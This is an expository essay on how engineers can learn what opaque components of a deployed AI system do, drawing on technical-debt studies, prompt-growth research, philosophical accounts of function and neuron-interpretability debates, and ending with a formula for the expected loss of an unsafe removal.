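# How to find out what an opaque part of a deployed AI system does when removing it is unsafe

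## Components of a deployed AI system and how knowledge of them is lost

Meta's 2023 language model LLaMA2-13B runs on about 13 billion numbers produced by training. One of them, in a scaling step near the model's input, has no purpose that anyone designed or wrote down. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that resetting this number to its value before training raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 5.865 to 83,224.

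A deployed AI system is one whose output people or other programs already rely on. Its many components are the parts that someone can single out and change, such as weights, neurons, lines of the prompt, input features, filters and pieces of serving code. A component's function is what it contributes to the system's behaviour under stated conditions. The people who run the system know some of these functions well, but for other components they have only a name, a location and perhaps some hearsay. The direct way to find out more is to remove the component and see what changes, which is often sensible on a laboratory copy. On a live system, removal may break the service for everyone who depends on it or disable a safeguard without any visible sign, so engineers have to learn what they can while the component stays in place. How much they can learn depends on where the component sits and how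 the knowledge of it was lost.

### Weights, context and surrounding software

Components sit in three places. One is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They stay the same between requests until someone retrains the model, and an engineer can single out anything from one number to a whole layer.

The context is everything the model receives as input for a request. It includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's message), worked examples, retrieved documents, and any of the model's earlier reasoning or notes that the software stores and feeds back to it. Coding agents, which are language models that edit software with some independence, usually get standing instructions in a context file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census that found agent instructions in 26.3% of 22,854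 popular repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. Stored notes are awkward components because the staff may never have written or read them. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) lists stale memory and unclear rules for writing to it among an agent's lasting liabilities, since old errors in memory can influence later behaviour.

The rest is ordinary software. In a classical prediction system, it computes the input features, which are the quantities the model receives about each case, such as the age of an account. It also filters inputs and outputs, and the serving code passes requests to the model and returns its answers. Around a language model, this software is called the harness, and it supplies the model's prompt, tools and memory. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) uses a harness with seven kinds of component that can be edited separately, including tool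 descriptions, middleware, skills and long-term memory. The harness can matter as much as the choice of model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 programming tasks (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another, though the sixfold ratio is unreliable with so few tasks solved.

Components in one part of a deployed AI system often compensate for flaws in another. A prompt line may exist only because the weights produce an unwanted behavior, and a filter may exist only because the prompt line does not always prevent that behavior. Someone who studies only the weights, only the prompt or only the filters will miss these dependencies.

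### The vocabulary of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words or pieces of words). As *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) outlines, the model has a learned vector for each token, processes these vectors through a stack of layers, and uses a final projection to produce its output.

The residual stream carries information between layers. It holds a running sum of vectors at each token position, and each layer reads from that sum and adds to it through its attention heads and its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to the current token and every earlier one, then adds the weighted average of information from those tokens to the stream at the current position. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the incoming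 vector's entries, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and adds its own output vector to the stream, scaled by the result.

LLaMA2 also rescales the vector before each of these steps and multiplies every dimension by a learned weight. The number in the opening case is the weight for dimension 2100 in one layer. Multiplying it by ten also wrecked the model, raising perplexity to 4,363. Disturbing the weight for the same dimension in the previous layer had no effect on the output. An engineer who knew only that both weights scale dimension 2100 could not have known which was safe to change.

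At the end of the stack the model gives every possible next token a score, the logit. Probabilities follow by exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total, so if only two tokens were possible and their logits were 3 and 1, the probabilities would be about 88% and 12%. Perplexity summarises how well those probabilities fit real text:

perplexity = exp( average of −ln p(actual next token) )

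A model that spreads its probability evenly over k tokens has a perplexity of k. The intact LLaMA2-13B had a perplexity of 5.865, about the same as choosing uniformly among six tokens. Its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a perplexity of 32,000. The damaged model's perplexity was even higher, which means it gave high probability to wrong tokens.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons.

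### Learned components, which nobody specified

People understand some components of a deployed AI system only roughly because no explanation of them ever existed. This is true of the learned parts. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training objective, and training then adjusts billions of weights to reduce the error. This process never produces a statement of what any weight is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the mechanisms inside trained networks, states that developers need not understand the mechanisms behind a model's capabilities and in almost all cases do not.

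Guessing what a component does from how a person would do the same task is unreliable. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, which a person would do by adding and carrying. The network instead used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. They also cite image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. An engineer who found the component responsible and saw it respond to photographs of fish could easily have called it a fish detector, even though it would have failed on a fish in the water.

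It isn't clear what the parts of a neural network are. The architecture divides it into neurons, heads and layers, but Sharkey and colleagues argue that the network's computations do not follow these divisions, since single neurons and heads tend to respond to several unrelated things. How legible neurons are is disputed. An engineer who asks what neuron 4,012 does may be asking about a fragment of several mechanisms.

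### Designed components, whose reasons get lost

Somebody once had a reason for each prompt line, feature and filter, but that reason can be lost when the person who knew it leaves, or when the component was added in a large batch that nobody examined item by item. Some components were workarounds for a fault that has since gone away, and others suited a model that the operator has since replaced. Software engineers use the term technical debt for the extra work that such shortcuts build up, after a metaphor that Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992.

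*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, was the first systematic statement of the problem for machine learning. It starts with entanglement. A model learns how much weight to give each input in the presence of all the others, so if the typical values of one input shift, or someone adds or drops an input, the best weights for the rest can change. Sculley and colleagues call this "changing anything changes everything", and extend it to learning settings, sampling methods, thresholds and the selection of data. A component's contribution therefore depends on the rest of the system and can change when the rest does.

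A correction cascade starts when a team has a model for one problem, needs one for a slightly different problem, and trains a small second model to correct the first one's output. Someone may then add a third model to correct the second. Suppose the original model estimates delivery times ten minutes too high and the second model has learned to subtract ten. The original error looks like something to fix, but an engineer who fixes it makes the final estimate ten minutes too low, because the rest of the system has come to depend on the error. Sculley and colleagues call the end state an improvement deadlock, in which making any single component more accurate makes the whole system worse.

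A system may also use a component's output without the component's owners knowing. Such a system is called an undeclared consumer. For example, a model writes its scores to a log, and another team builds a system that uses them. Part of the model's function then lies in a system its owners don't know about, so studying the model more closely will not reveal it. Sculley and colleagues say undeclared consumers are hard to detect unless access restrictions or strict service agreements force them to declare themselves.

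Input features that add little or nothing can be sorted by how they got into the system. A legacy feature was useful early on, but newer features made it redundant and nobody noticed. Bundled features arrive together because a team tests them as a group, finds that the group helps, and keeps all of it under deadline pressure. An epsilon feature improves accuracy so little that it hardly justifies the added complexity. Two correlated features move together, but only one is close to the actual cause, and the learning method credits both equally or picks the wrong one.

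A model can give weight to the wrong feature, as an invented example shows. A courier firm trains a model to predict delays using data from 100 days. Deliveries ran 20 minutes late on the 30 days when it rained. The model has two features, a rain gauge and a flag that shows whether the wet-weather crew is on duty. Dispatchers called in the crew on all 30 wet days and no others, but the gauge was broken on three of those days and recorded no rain. The flag therefore matches the delays perfectly, while the gauge misses three. A least-squares fit gives the flag a weight of 20 minutes and the gauge a weight of zero, although the rain, not the crew, causes the delays. Anyone reading the weights would conclude that the gauge is useless and the flag essential. If the firm later keeps the crew on duty every day, the model will predict a 20-minute delay even on dry days.

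Sculley and colleagues recommend finding surplus features by leaving out one at a time and evaluating the result. In the courier example, retraining without the gauge does not reduce the model's performance, and retraining without the flag reduces it very little because the model uses the gauge instead. By that test, both features look close to surplus, but dropping both would leave the model with no information about the weather.

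A feature that contributes little on average can still be unsafe to remove. Sculley and colleagues imagine a retailer that moves to a new product numbering scheme and keeps both the old and new numbers as features in its model. New products have only new numbers, but the model still relies on the old numbers for some of the older products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and predictions for those products fail.

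*Hidden Technical Debt* draws on the experience of engineers at one very large company and contains no measurements, so it does not show how common any of these patterns is. Other researchers have since begun counting such patterns in systems built on language models.

### The same debt in systems built on language models

Developers usually don't record their reasons when they write or change a prompt. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 repositories. Of the 931 associated commit messages (the notes that developers save with each change), 204 mentioned the prompt, and 62 gave any specifics about what had changed or why. Additions made up 30.1% of the changes and removals 8.8%. An automatic classifier labelled about 60% of the commits as new feature development, which would mean that developers usually edit prompts alongside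 other work, but the best comparable classifiers are right only about half the time.

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a preprint and the largest study so far, follows 247,694 instructions through the history of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a context file grew by 226% over the file's life, and the median file ended with 39. Only 0.9% of instructions came with a record of why someone had added them. Maintainers seldom removed single lines. Two thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so in rewrites that discarded at least three quarters of a file, after which the file grew again, faster than before.

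Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why an instruction is there and then do not dare to delete it. A small model makes this precise. Let h(a) be the chance that a maintainer deletes an instruction at age a, counted in commits. A careful maintainer deletes only if the reason is still recoverable, which has probability e^(−ba), and if the instruction also turns out to be surplus, with probability s(a). So

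h(a) ≈ e^(−ba) · s(a)

An instruction's chance of never being deleted is the product of (1 − h(a)) over all ages. Because the sum of e^(−ba) over all ages is finite, this product stays above zero, so a fixed share of instructions remains permanently and the file grows steadily. The fit to the repositories puts b at about 0.222, which implies that the reason for an instruction has a half-life of 3.1 commits and that 74.5% of instructions are never deleted. The 74.5% is extrapolated from the fitted curve rather than counted directly.

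Other mechanisms could also make files grow. Maintainers delete old instructions less often than new ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if instructions were just going out of date. Maintainers with a fixed amount of time would also delete less per line as a file gets longer, and Chakrabarti finds some sign of this, but the effect of age remains after controlling for file size. Perhaps most tellingly, people delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which fits the idea that the author still knows what the line was for. Chakrabarti acknowledges that all of this evidence is correlational.

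An experiment in the same preprint varied whether the reasons for instructions were recorded. One language model maintained a prompt for another over 51 rounds and learned only which outputs failed some hidden requirement. When the maintainer could attach a comment to each instruction giving the reason for it, the prompt ended 1.4% larger than the reference. Without comments it ended 211.3% larger, and both versions met the same 44.0% of the requirements. So in that setting most of the extra instructions did nothing useful, but the maintainer had no safe way to tell which ones.

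A smaller test on real context files suggests that deleting instructions without knowing the reasons for them makes an agent's work worse. In eleven cases, rewrites by the repositories' own maintainers cut the average file from 111.4 instructions to 27.4, and the share of relevant instructions that an agent's work satisfied fell from 42.1% to 37.5%. An AI maintainer that had reasons reconstructed from the project's history cut the average only to 92.4 instructions, and the share rose to 44.2%. The sample is tiny and AI judges did the scoring, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

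Much as in the courier example, testing cannot easily replace the lost reasons, because two instructions may cover the same requirement, so that removing either does no harm but removing both does. Ruling this out means testing every combination, which is 2ⁿ for n instructions, or about 550 billion for the median file of 39 instructions. Teams also test prompts too little because, as Dingler (2026) points out in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, every evaluation costs money and takes time, whereas conventional tests are practically free to run. Dingler calls what accumulates "prompt debt". Examples include "do not apologize", a stray "IMPORTANT!!!" whose origin nobody knows, and a performance baseline that only a former employee remembered. Prompts record instructions but not why they were added, which is easy to overlook because plain language seems to document itself.

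In *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026) describe prompt growth as a direct descendant of the correction cascade. Teams append local instructions ("be polite", "do not promise refunds", "respond in JSON") until nobody can edit the prompt safely. The paper's argument is conceptual and includes no data, but it is consistent with the growth that Chakrabarti measured.

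Workarounds leave more of a trace, because developers sometimes admit to them in comments. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, searched 159 repositories of language-model software for such admissions. They found kinds that older taxonomies lacked, such as a hack to make up for a missing official tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and code to delete "once accelerate is updated" (accelerate is an outside library). Developers rarely removed the first admitted shortcut in a file. The removal rate was 4.2%, the same as for ordinary software and higher than the 2.8% for older machine-learning projects, so this permanence is not new. The automatic detector also produced many false positives. Of the 377 hits the researchers read by hand, 166 were not admissions of technical debt.

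Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, found that prompts were the largest source of admitted debt specific to language models, accounting for 66 of 998 sampled comments. All the categories specific to language models made up 181 of the 998, so most of the debt developers admit to in these projects is not specific to language models. Both studies can count only debt that developers noticed and commented on, so they miss prompt lines whose purpose everyone has forgotten.

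Model upgrades are perhaps the most distinctive way to lose an explanation, since the component and its documentation can both stay the same. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed 80 more. They reverse Sculley's phrase to describe the problem as "change nothing, change everything". The provider updates the model, and an agent behaves differently even though nobody has touched its code or prompts. Dingler cites a measured case from 2023, in which the March version of GPT-4 was right 84% of the time on a task and the June version only 51% of the time on the same task. When upgrades improved the model, interviewees described fallbacks and rules that had compensated for the weaker model and then held back the stronger one. Often only the developers knew the reasons for these parts, and one interviewee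 recovered them by asking.

The interviewees came mostly from large technology companies, partly through the researchers' own contacts, so they may not be typical. Still, the same pattern appears elsewhere. According to *Build or Adopt?* (2026), Volvo's custom harness for testing car interfaces needs revision with every generation of model, because a new model may mark a task as finished earlier or later than the old one, or repeat an action that the old one did not. Better models do not always make old scaffolding disposable. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026) compares the development of three harnesses and finds that one lost parts as models improved, while another accumulated recovery code and catalogues of model quirks. A maintainer who looks at a five-line special case in such a catalogue has to work out whether the quirk still exists.

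### What it means to understand a component roughly

Someone who roughly understands a component can say when it is active or why it was added, but cannot predict what the system would do without it. In daily work, this usually passes for understanding. Researchers can often say when a learned component is active, such as a neuron that responds to French text or a head that attends to the previous token. This does not tell them whether anything later in the network uses the component's output. For a designed component, such as a line in a prompt, someone may remember that a colleague added it after a customer complained about a refund, but not know whether the current model still needs it or whether something else has come to rely on it.

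## What it means for a component to have a function

Someone who roughly understands a component usually has a short label for it. A label like "the John neuron" could mean that the neuron responds to the name John, that it makes the name more likely to come next, or that the model could not produce the name without it. These are separate claims, and only the last describes what would happen if the neuron were removed.

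An exact definition of function starts from the behaviour of the whole system. Let B be something measurable about that behaviour, such as the logit of one token, and let x be an input. B(x) is the value for the intact system, and B₋c(x) is the value when something uninformative stands in for the output of component c. The component's effect on that input is

Δc(x) = B(x) − B₋c(x)

Different kinds of ablation replace the output of a component c with different stand-ins, and the choice of stand-in can change the effects found. The function of c is the pattern in these effects over a stated range of inputs, together with the route by which the rest of the system turns c's output into those effects.

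The route matters because two components can have the same effect in different ways. Suppose either of two prompt lines would stop a support bot from promising refunds. One tells the model to refuse, and the other tells it to pass the customer to a human colleague. Whichever line the operator uses, deleting it brings the refund promises back. But if the operator closes the help desk, only the instruction to refuse still works.

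### What people mistake for function

What activates a learned component is easy to observe, and researchers have often mistaken it for the component's function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the token "John" more likely on two unrelated questions, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John, so someone relying on it would know when the neuron fires but not how it affects the output.

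Knowing what a component writes helps establish its function, but later components may ignore or cancel that output. In 2019, Nick Cammarata, now a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, and Chris Olah studied InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model, and found a car detector whose output went into a set of neurons for dogs. From this they inferred that the dog neurons stored the car information for later neurons to recover. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a much-debated essay of October 2026, Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

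A third property of a component is how much performance depends on it. Resetting a single number ruined LLaMA2-13B's performance, so the model clearly depends on that number, but the damage doesn't show what the number contributes. Low dependence is just as uninformative, since other components may make up for the loss.

People also confuse what a component does with why it is there. In the courier example, the flag for the wet-weather crew has its weight because it happened to match past delays, but it now lengthens every prediction when the crew is on duty, whether or not it is raining. Philosophers have argued for half a century about which of these "function" should refer to.

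### Causal role and selection history

*Functions* (Wright, 1973) defines a thing's function by its history. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. Wright wanted to separate functions from lucky accidents, and his definition does this well in ordinary cases.

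In *Functional Analysis*, Robert Cummins (1975) explained a capacity of a whole system, such as the body's capacity to transport oxygen, by the simpler capacities of its parts and the way they work together. On his account, a part's function is the capacity that such an explanation assigns to it, and it doesn't have to explain why the part is there. The heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of circulation. Someone who analysed how doctors detect a faulty valve by ear could also give the heart's thumping a function.

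Critics object that this account is too permissive, because almost any effect contributes to some capacity of some larger system. Cummins's partial answer was that an analysis explains more when the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity being explained and different in kind from it, and when more of the explanation comes from how the parts are organised. This standard is useful for neural networks. For example, explaining a model's good grammar by pointing to a "grammar neuron" fails it, because the neuron's supposed capacity is the one that needed explaining.

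Christopher Boorse objected to Wright's account in 1976 with the case of a leaking gas hose. The leak persists because the gas knocks out anyone who comes to repair the hose, so by Wright's definition the leak's function is to knock people out. The same problem arises with prompts. If a line in a context file survives because maintainers are afraid to delete it, as Chakrabarti proposes, then by Wright's definition, taken literally, the line's function is to frighten maintainers.

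For a learned component, the relevant history is training. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in small steps in the direction that reduces the loss, which is the measure of error on the training data. Many developers add weight decay, which also shrinks each weight slightly at every step. In its simplest form the update is

w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + λw)

where L is the loss, η sets the step size and λ the strength of the decay. Once training has settled, the bracket is about zero, so ∂L/∂w ≈ −λw. Shrinking the weight by a small fraction ε would then raise the loss by about ελw². A weight that remains well away from zero is therefore there because of what it does for the loss, which is close to what Wright asks for. Without weight decay the argument fails, since a useless weight may just have stayed near its random starting value.

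The argument is also weaker for anything larger than a single weight. Natural selection acts on many competing organisms, whereas gradient descent adjusts one network. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, the pseudonymous author CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began with the idea of circuits as "units of selection" under gradient descent, but came to think that this takes the hard part for granted. The idea's predictions depend heavily on what counts as a circuit and as its environment, and the obvious choices seem inconsistent. Until someone settles these definitions, it is unclear which group of weights has the selection history.

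The two accounts can disagree in a way that matters for removal. Suppose a neuron learned to fire on email addresses because this helped the model predict web pages. Later the operator builds a privacy filter that reads the neuron's activation and blocks the answer when it is high. On Cummins's account the neuron now functions as a leak detector, relative to the deployed system's capacity to protect personal data. On Wright's account it doesn't, because training kept the neuron for predicting text and finished before the filter existed. An engineer who went by the history could confirm that the model predicts text just as well without the neuron, delete it, and disable the privacy filter without noticing. (If the operator later decides to keep the neuron for the sake of the filter, Wright's account assigns it the new function as well.)

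The disagreement can also occur in the opposite direction. A neuron that training kept because it helped predict the footers of old web forums has a function on Wright's account, but it may contribute nothing to the deployed service if no customer request resembles such a footer.

Cummins's account is more useful for decisions about removal, because they depend on what the system does now. A component's history can still suggest what to test. If an engineer can work out which training texts favoured the component, they can test those texts as inputs on which removing it might do harm, even if the texts have not come up in recent traffic.

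### A nearly complete claim: the copy suppression head

A complete claim about a component's function includes the input condition under which the component acts, the effect it then has, the range of inputs tested, and the share of the component's total effect that the description accounts for. The last two are often missing, and without them a correct observation can lead to a wrong conclusion.

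L10H7 is an attention head (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero) in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found that L10H7 lowered the logit of the right answer, which is "Mary" in this example. The model would therefore seem to perform better on those sentences without it.

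In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found what the same head does on ordinary web text. For example, the phrase "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war". Earlier layers raise the logit of "love", because words that have already appeared in a text often appear again. L10H7 compares what the model is about to predict with the earlier tokens and attends to "love". It then adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" with the higher logit. In the sentence about Mary and John, the right answer is a repeated word, so the same mechanism lowers its logit.

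Part of the evidence comes directly from the weights, so it does not depend on anyone's choice of example sentences. For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression accounts for, the researchers removed everything else the head does. A head's output is a sum of pieces, one for each token it attends to. They kept a piece only if its token was among the 5% of tokens in the context that the model predicted most strongly at that point. From each of these pieces, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of that token. They replaced the rest with averages over many texts.

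They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q over the possible next tokens, this is

D(p, q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

It is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. The share of the head's effect explained is

share = 1 − D(intact, only copy suppression) / D(intact, head averaged out)

For example, if averaging out the whole head gave a divergence of 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.0231, the share would be 76.9%. McDougall and colleagues report that share, but the two divergences here are invented to show the arithmetic.

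The remaining 23.1% may be weaker versions of the same behaviour that the strict rules for keeping pieces excluded, or it may be something else. The share explained is an average, so it would hardly change if the head did some unrelated and important job on one text in 10,000. The test used web text, so a company that runs the model on medical records or program code would have to repeat it on that data. L10H7 also counteracts the heads that copy, which complicates any attempt to ablate those heads instead.

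Even with these gaps, an engineer can use the claim to predict what removing the head would do. The model should repeat words from the context too readily, and the change should be largest where the earlier layers strongly predict a wrong repetition.

### Whether most neurons have one main job

It took five researchers to describe that one head. GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, has 307,200 neurons, so it matters whether neurons have short descriptions. By 2023 most researchers thought they did not. Anthropic concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. In the small model Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable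 by its most generous measure.

The usual explanation was superposition, which meant researchers had to untangle a network's concepts before studying anything, generally by training a second model such as a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata argues in an essay published on 15 October 2026, which he calls a working hypothesis, that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In 2020 he helped make it famous as a case of one neuron responding to two unrelated concepts. He now thinks it responds to a V shape they share. This explanation also fits images beyond the original cats and cars. The neuron fires for the faces of foxes and the corners of pool tables, and round shapes inhibit it.

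Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect new things related to what it already detects. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary. Another neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable to people. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words.

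The essay's headline number concerns neuron poles. Many current language models use gated neurons, whose activation is a product of two terms:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the incoming vector, g and u are vectors of learned weights, and SiLU is the function z/(1 + e^(−z)). The neuron adds a times its output vector to the residual stream. The activation a can be positive or negative, and these two signs, called poles, push the model in opposite directions. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that about 2–4% are not yet understood.

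These percentages depend on how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it, and on what counts as one thing. Cammarata acknowledges both points in a footnote. He adds that in smaller samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations, and he advises against relying heavily on any single score.

The jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison because the models and methods differ, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay and its reception. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the rise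 from 1.7%. Better tools and a more lenient standard could each explain it, but the two figures alone are not enough to separate their effects.

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This is a serious problem for the 90% figure, because any two things have something in common, and an auditor who tries hard enough can nearly always find a description that covers both. The V-shape reading avoids this problem because it also works for pool tables and foxes. The 90% figure would need the same sort of check across a large sample.

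Other critics doubt that the finding matters much even if it is true. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's number and Cammarata's can both be right, because a label for what a neuron mainly responds to describes only a small part of what the neuron does, and explaining each neuron would still not fully explain the network.

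Nanda also suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work on more ordinary combinations, in which small sets of neurons carry out arithmetic by rules of thumb, such as detecting that a number falls within some range. The neurons in such a set produce the sum together, even though each may have a clear label.

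Cammarata has conceded some of this. *Media Monitor* reports that he thinks some readers took his claims too far and that he considers the importance of combinations an open question. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the famous neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. The revised claim is easier to defend but leaves more room for Nanda's complaint, because a neuron that detects cats and cars by a shape they share could be counted as having one meaning or two.

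*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper that the essay promised, appeared on 10 November 2026. All its authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sub-networks for each token. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped its firings into modes by the computation they take part in. This addresses a better question than whether the texts that activate a neuron seem related, though the paper does not repeat the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with overwhelmingly more causal effect than the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

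They also tested their descriptions by giving a language model only the description of a neuron and having it predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The model was 95% accurate when the alternatives were random text. Random text is an easy comparison because most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the 5% error rate applies equally to passages where it fires and where it does not. Out of 1,000 passages, the model would flag about 51, and about 50 of those would be false alarms.

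In a more demanding test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where it fires strongly. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to the most this method could recover. This figure measures something different from the 76.9% for copy suppression. A simulated activation still passes through the neuron's own output weights and the rest of the network, so the test shows that the description captures when and how strongly the neuron fires. McDougall and colleagues also had to describe what their head does to the output, and they removed everything their description left out.

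### What a label lets one predict about removal

A good label helps an engineer decide where to look for damage. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when they fire strongly, roughly in the top and bottom 3% of their activations. Removing a neuron should therefore make the most difference in those cases. If the label correctly identifies them, an engineer could test the removal on a few hundred well-chosen inputs and learn more than from a much larger random sample.

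The same research shows that few activations matter for any one token. When the researchers silenced the weakest 92.2% of each token's activations in the experts the model had selected for it, the loss rose by only 2.9%. This does not mean an operator could delete 92.2% of the neurons, because a neuron that is weak on one token may be strong on the next. A small average increase can also hide large damage on a few tokens. If 99% of tokens were unaffected, the loss on the remaining 1% could almost quadruple and the average would still rise by only 2.9%.

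The figure also comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token if loss could rise by the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction therefore means examining many more neurons in the larger models.

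What a label does not provide is the size of the damage. DeepMind ran a direct test of this in 2018, on image classifiers that are now mainly of historical interest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured how selective each neuron was for one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all the others. A "cat neuron" with an average of 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else would score 0.8. The researchers then deleted neurons by fixing their activity at zero and recorded how far the network's accuracy fell. The easily interpretable neurons were no more important than the confusing ones.

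Selectivity for a single class is a narrow measure of legibility. A neuron that responds to V shapes in cats, cars and foxes would score poorly, although Cammarata can describe it in two words. The study therefore leaves open whether neurons with good descriptions in the newer sense are important. It shows that how easily people can interpret a neuron is a separate property from how much the network needs it, so an engineer has to measure that need directly.

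Knowing what a single neuron represents is usually not enough to predict a large effect on the facts a model gets right. Shone and Dunlap generally had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. An engineer who deletes the John neuron, for example, should not expect the model to get the author of the fourth Gospel wrong. Their results on polysemanticity are more encouraging, since a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

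Rare modes are a greater danger because people tend to overlook them once a component is labeled with its main job. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. An engineer who removed it and checked only the model's answers about Colorado would test the label thoroughly but miss any effect on weather warnings.

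## When removing a component is unsafe

An engineer who removes a component may overlook an effect of the removal, as in the Colorado example. The removal is unsafe if such an effect could cause serious harm and the engineer cannot count on tests to reveal it before release or on being able to quickly undo the change and its effects.

A rough formula shows how these three quantities combine. If a removal is in fact harmful, the expected loss is

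loss = (1 − d) × (rT + F)

Here d is the chance that tests reveal the harm before release, r is the harm per day once the change is live, T is the number of days until someone notices and puts the component back, and F is the harm that remains after that.

Suppose that removing one component would stop a shop's chatbot from answering. This would cost $100,000 a day, but tests would miss the failure only once in 1,000 times and staff would repair it within a day, so the expected loss is $100. Removing another component would make the answers slightly worse and cost $500 a day. Tests would miss this four times in five and staff would take 30 days to notice, so the expected loss is $12,000. F is zero in both cases, but it is not zero when a patient has acted on a wrong answer or a trade has gone through, because restoring the component would not undo either.

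### Collapse, silent decline and harm elsewhere

Sudden collapse is often the easiest kind of harm to guard against. Resetting one weight made LLaMA2-13B useless, but anyone who tried this on a copy would notice from its first sentence of output and could repair the copy by restoring the old value. It is dangerous to try it on the live system first.

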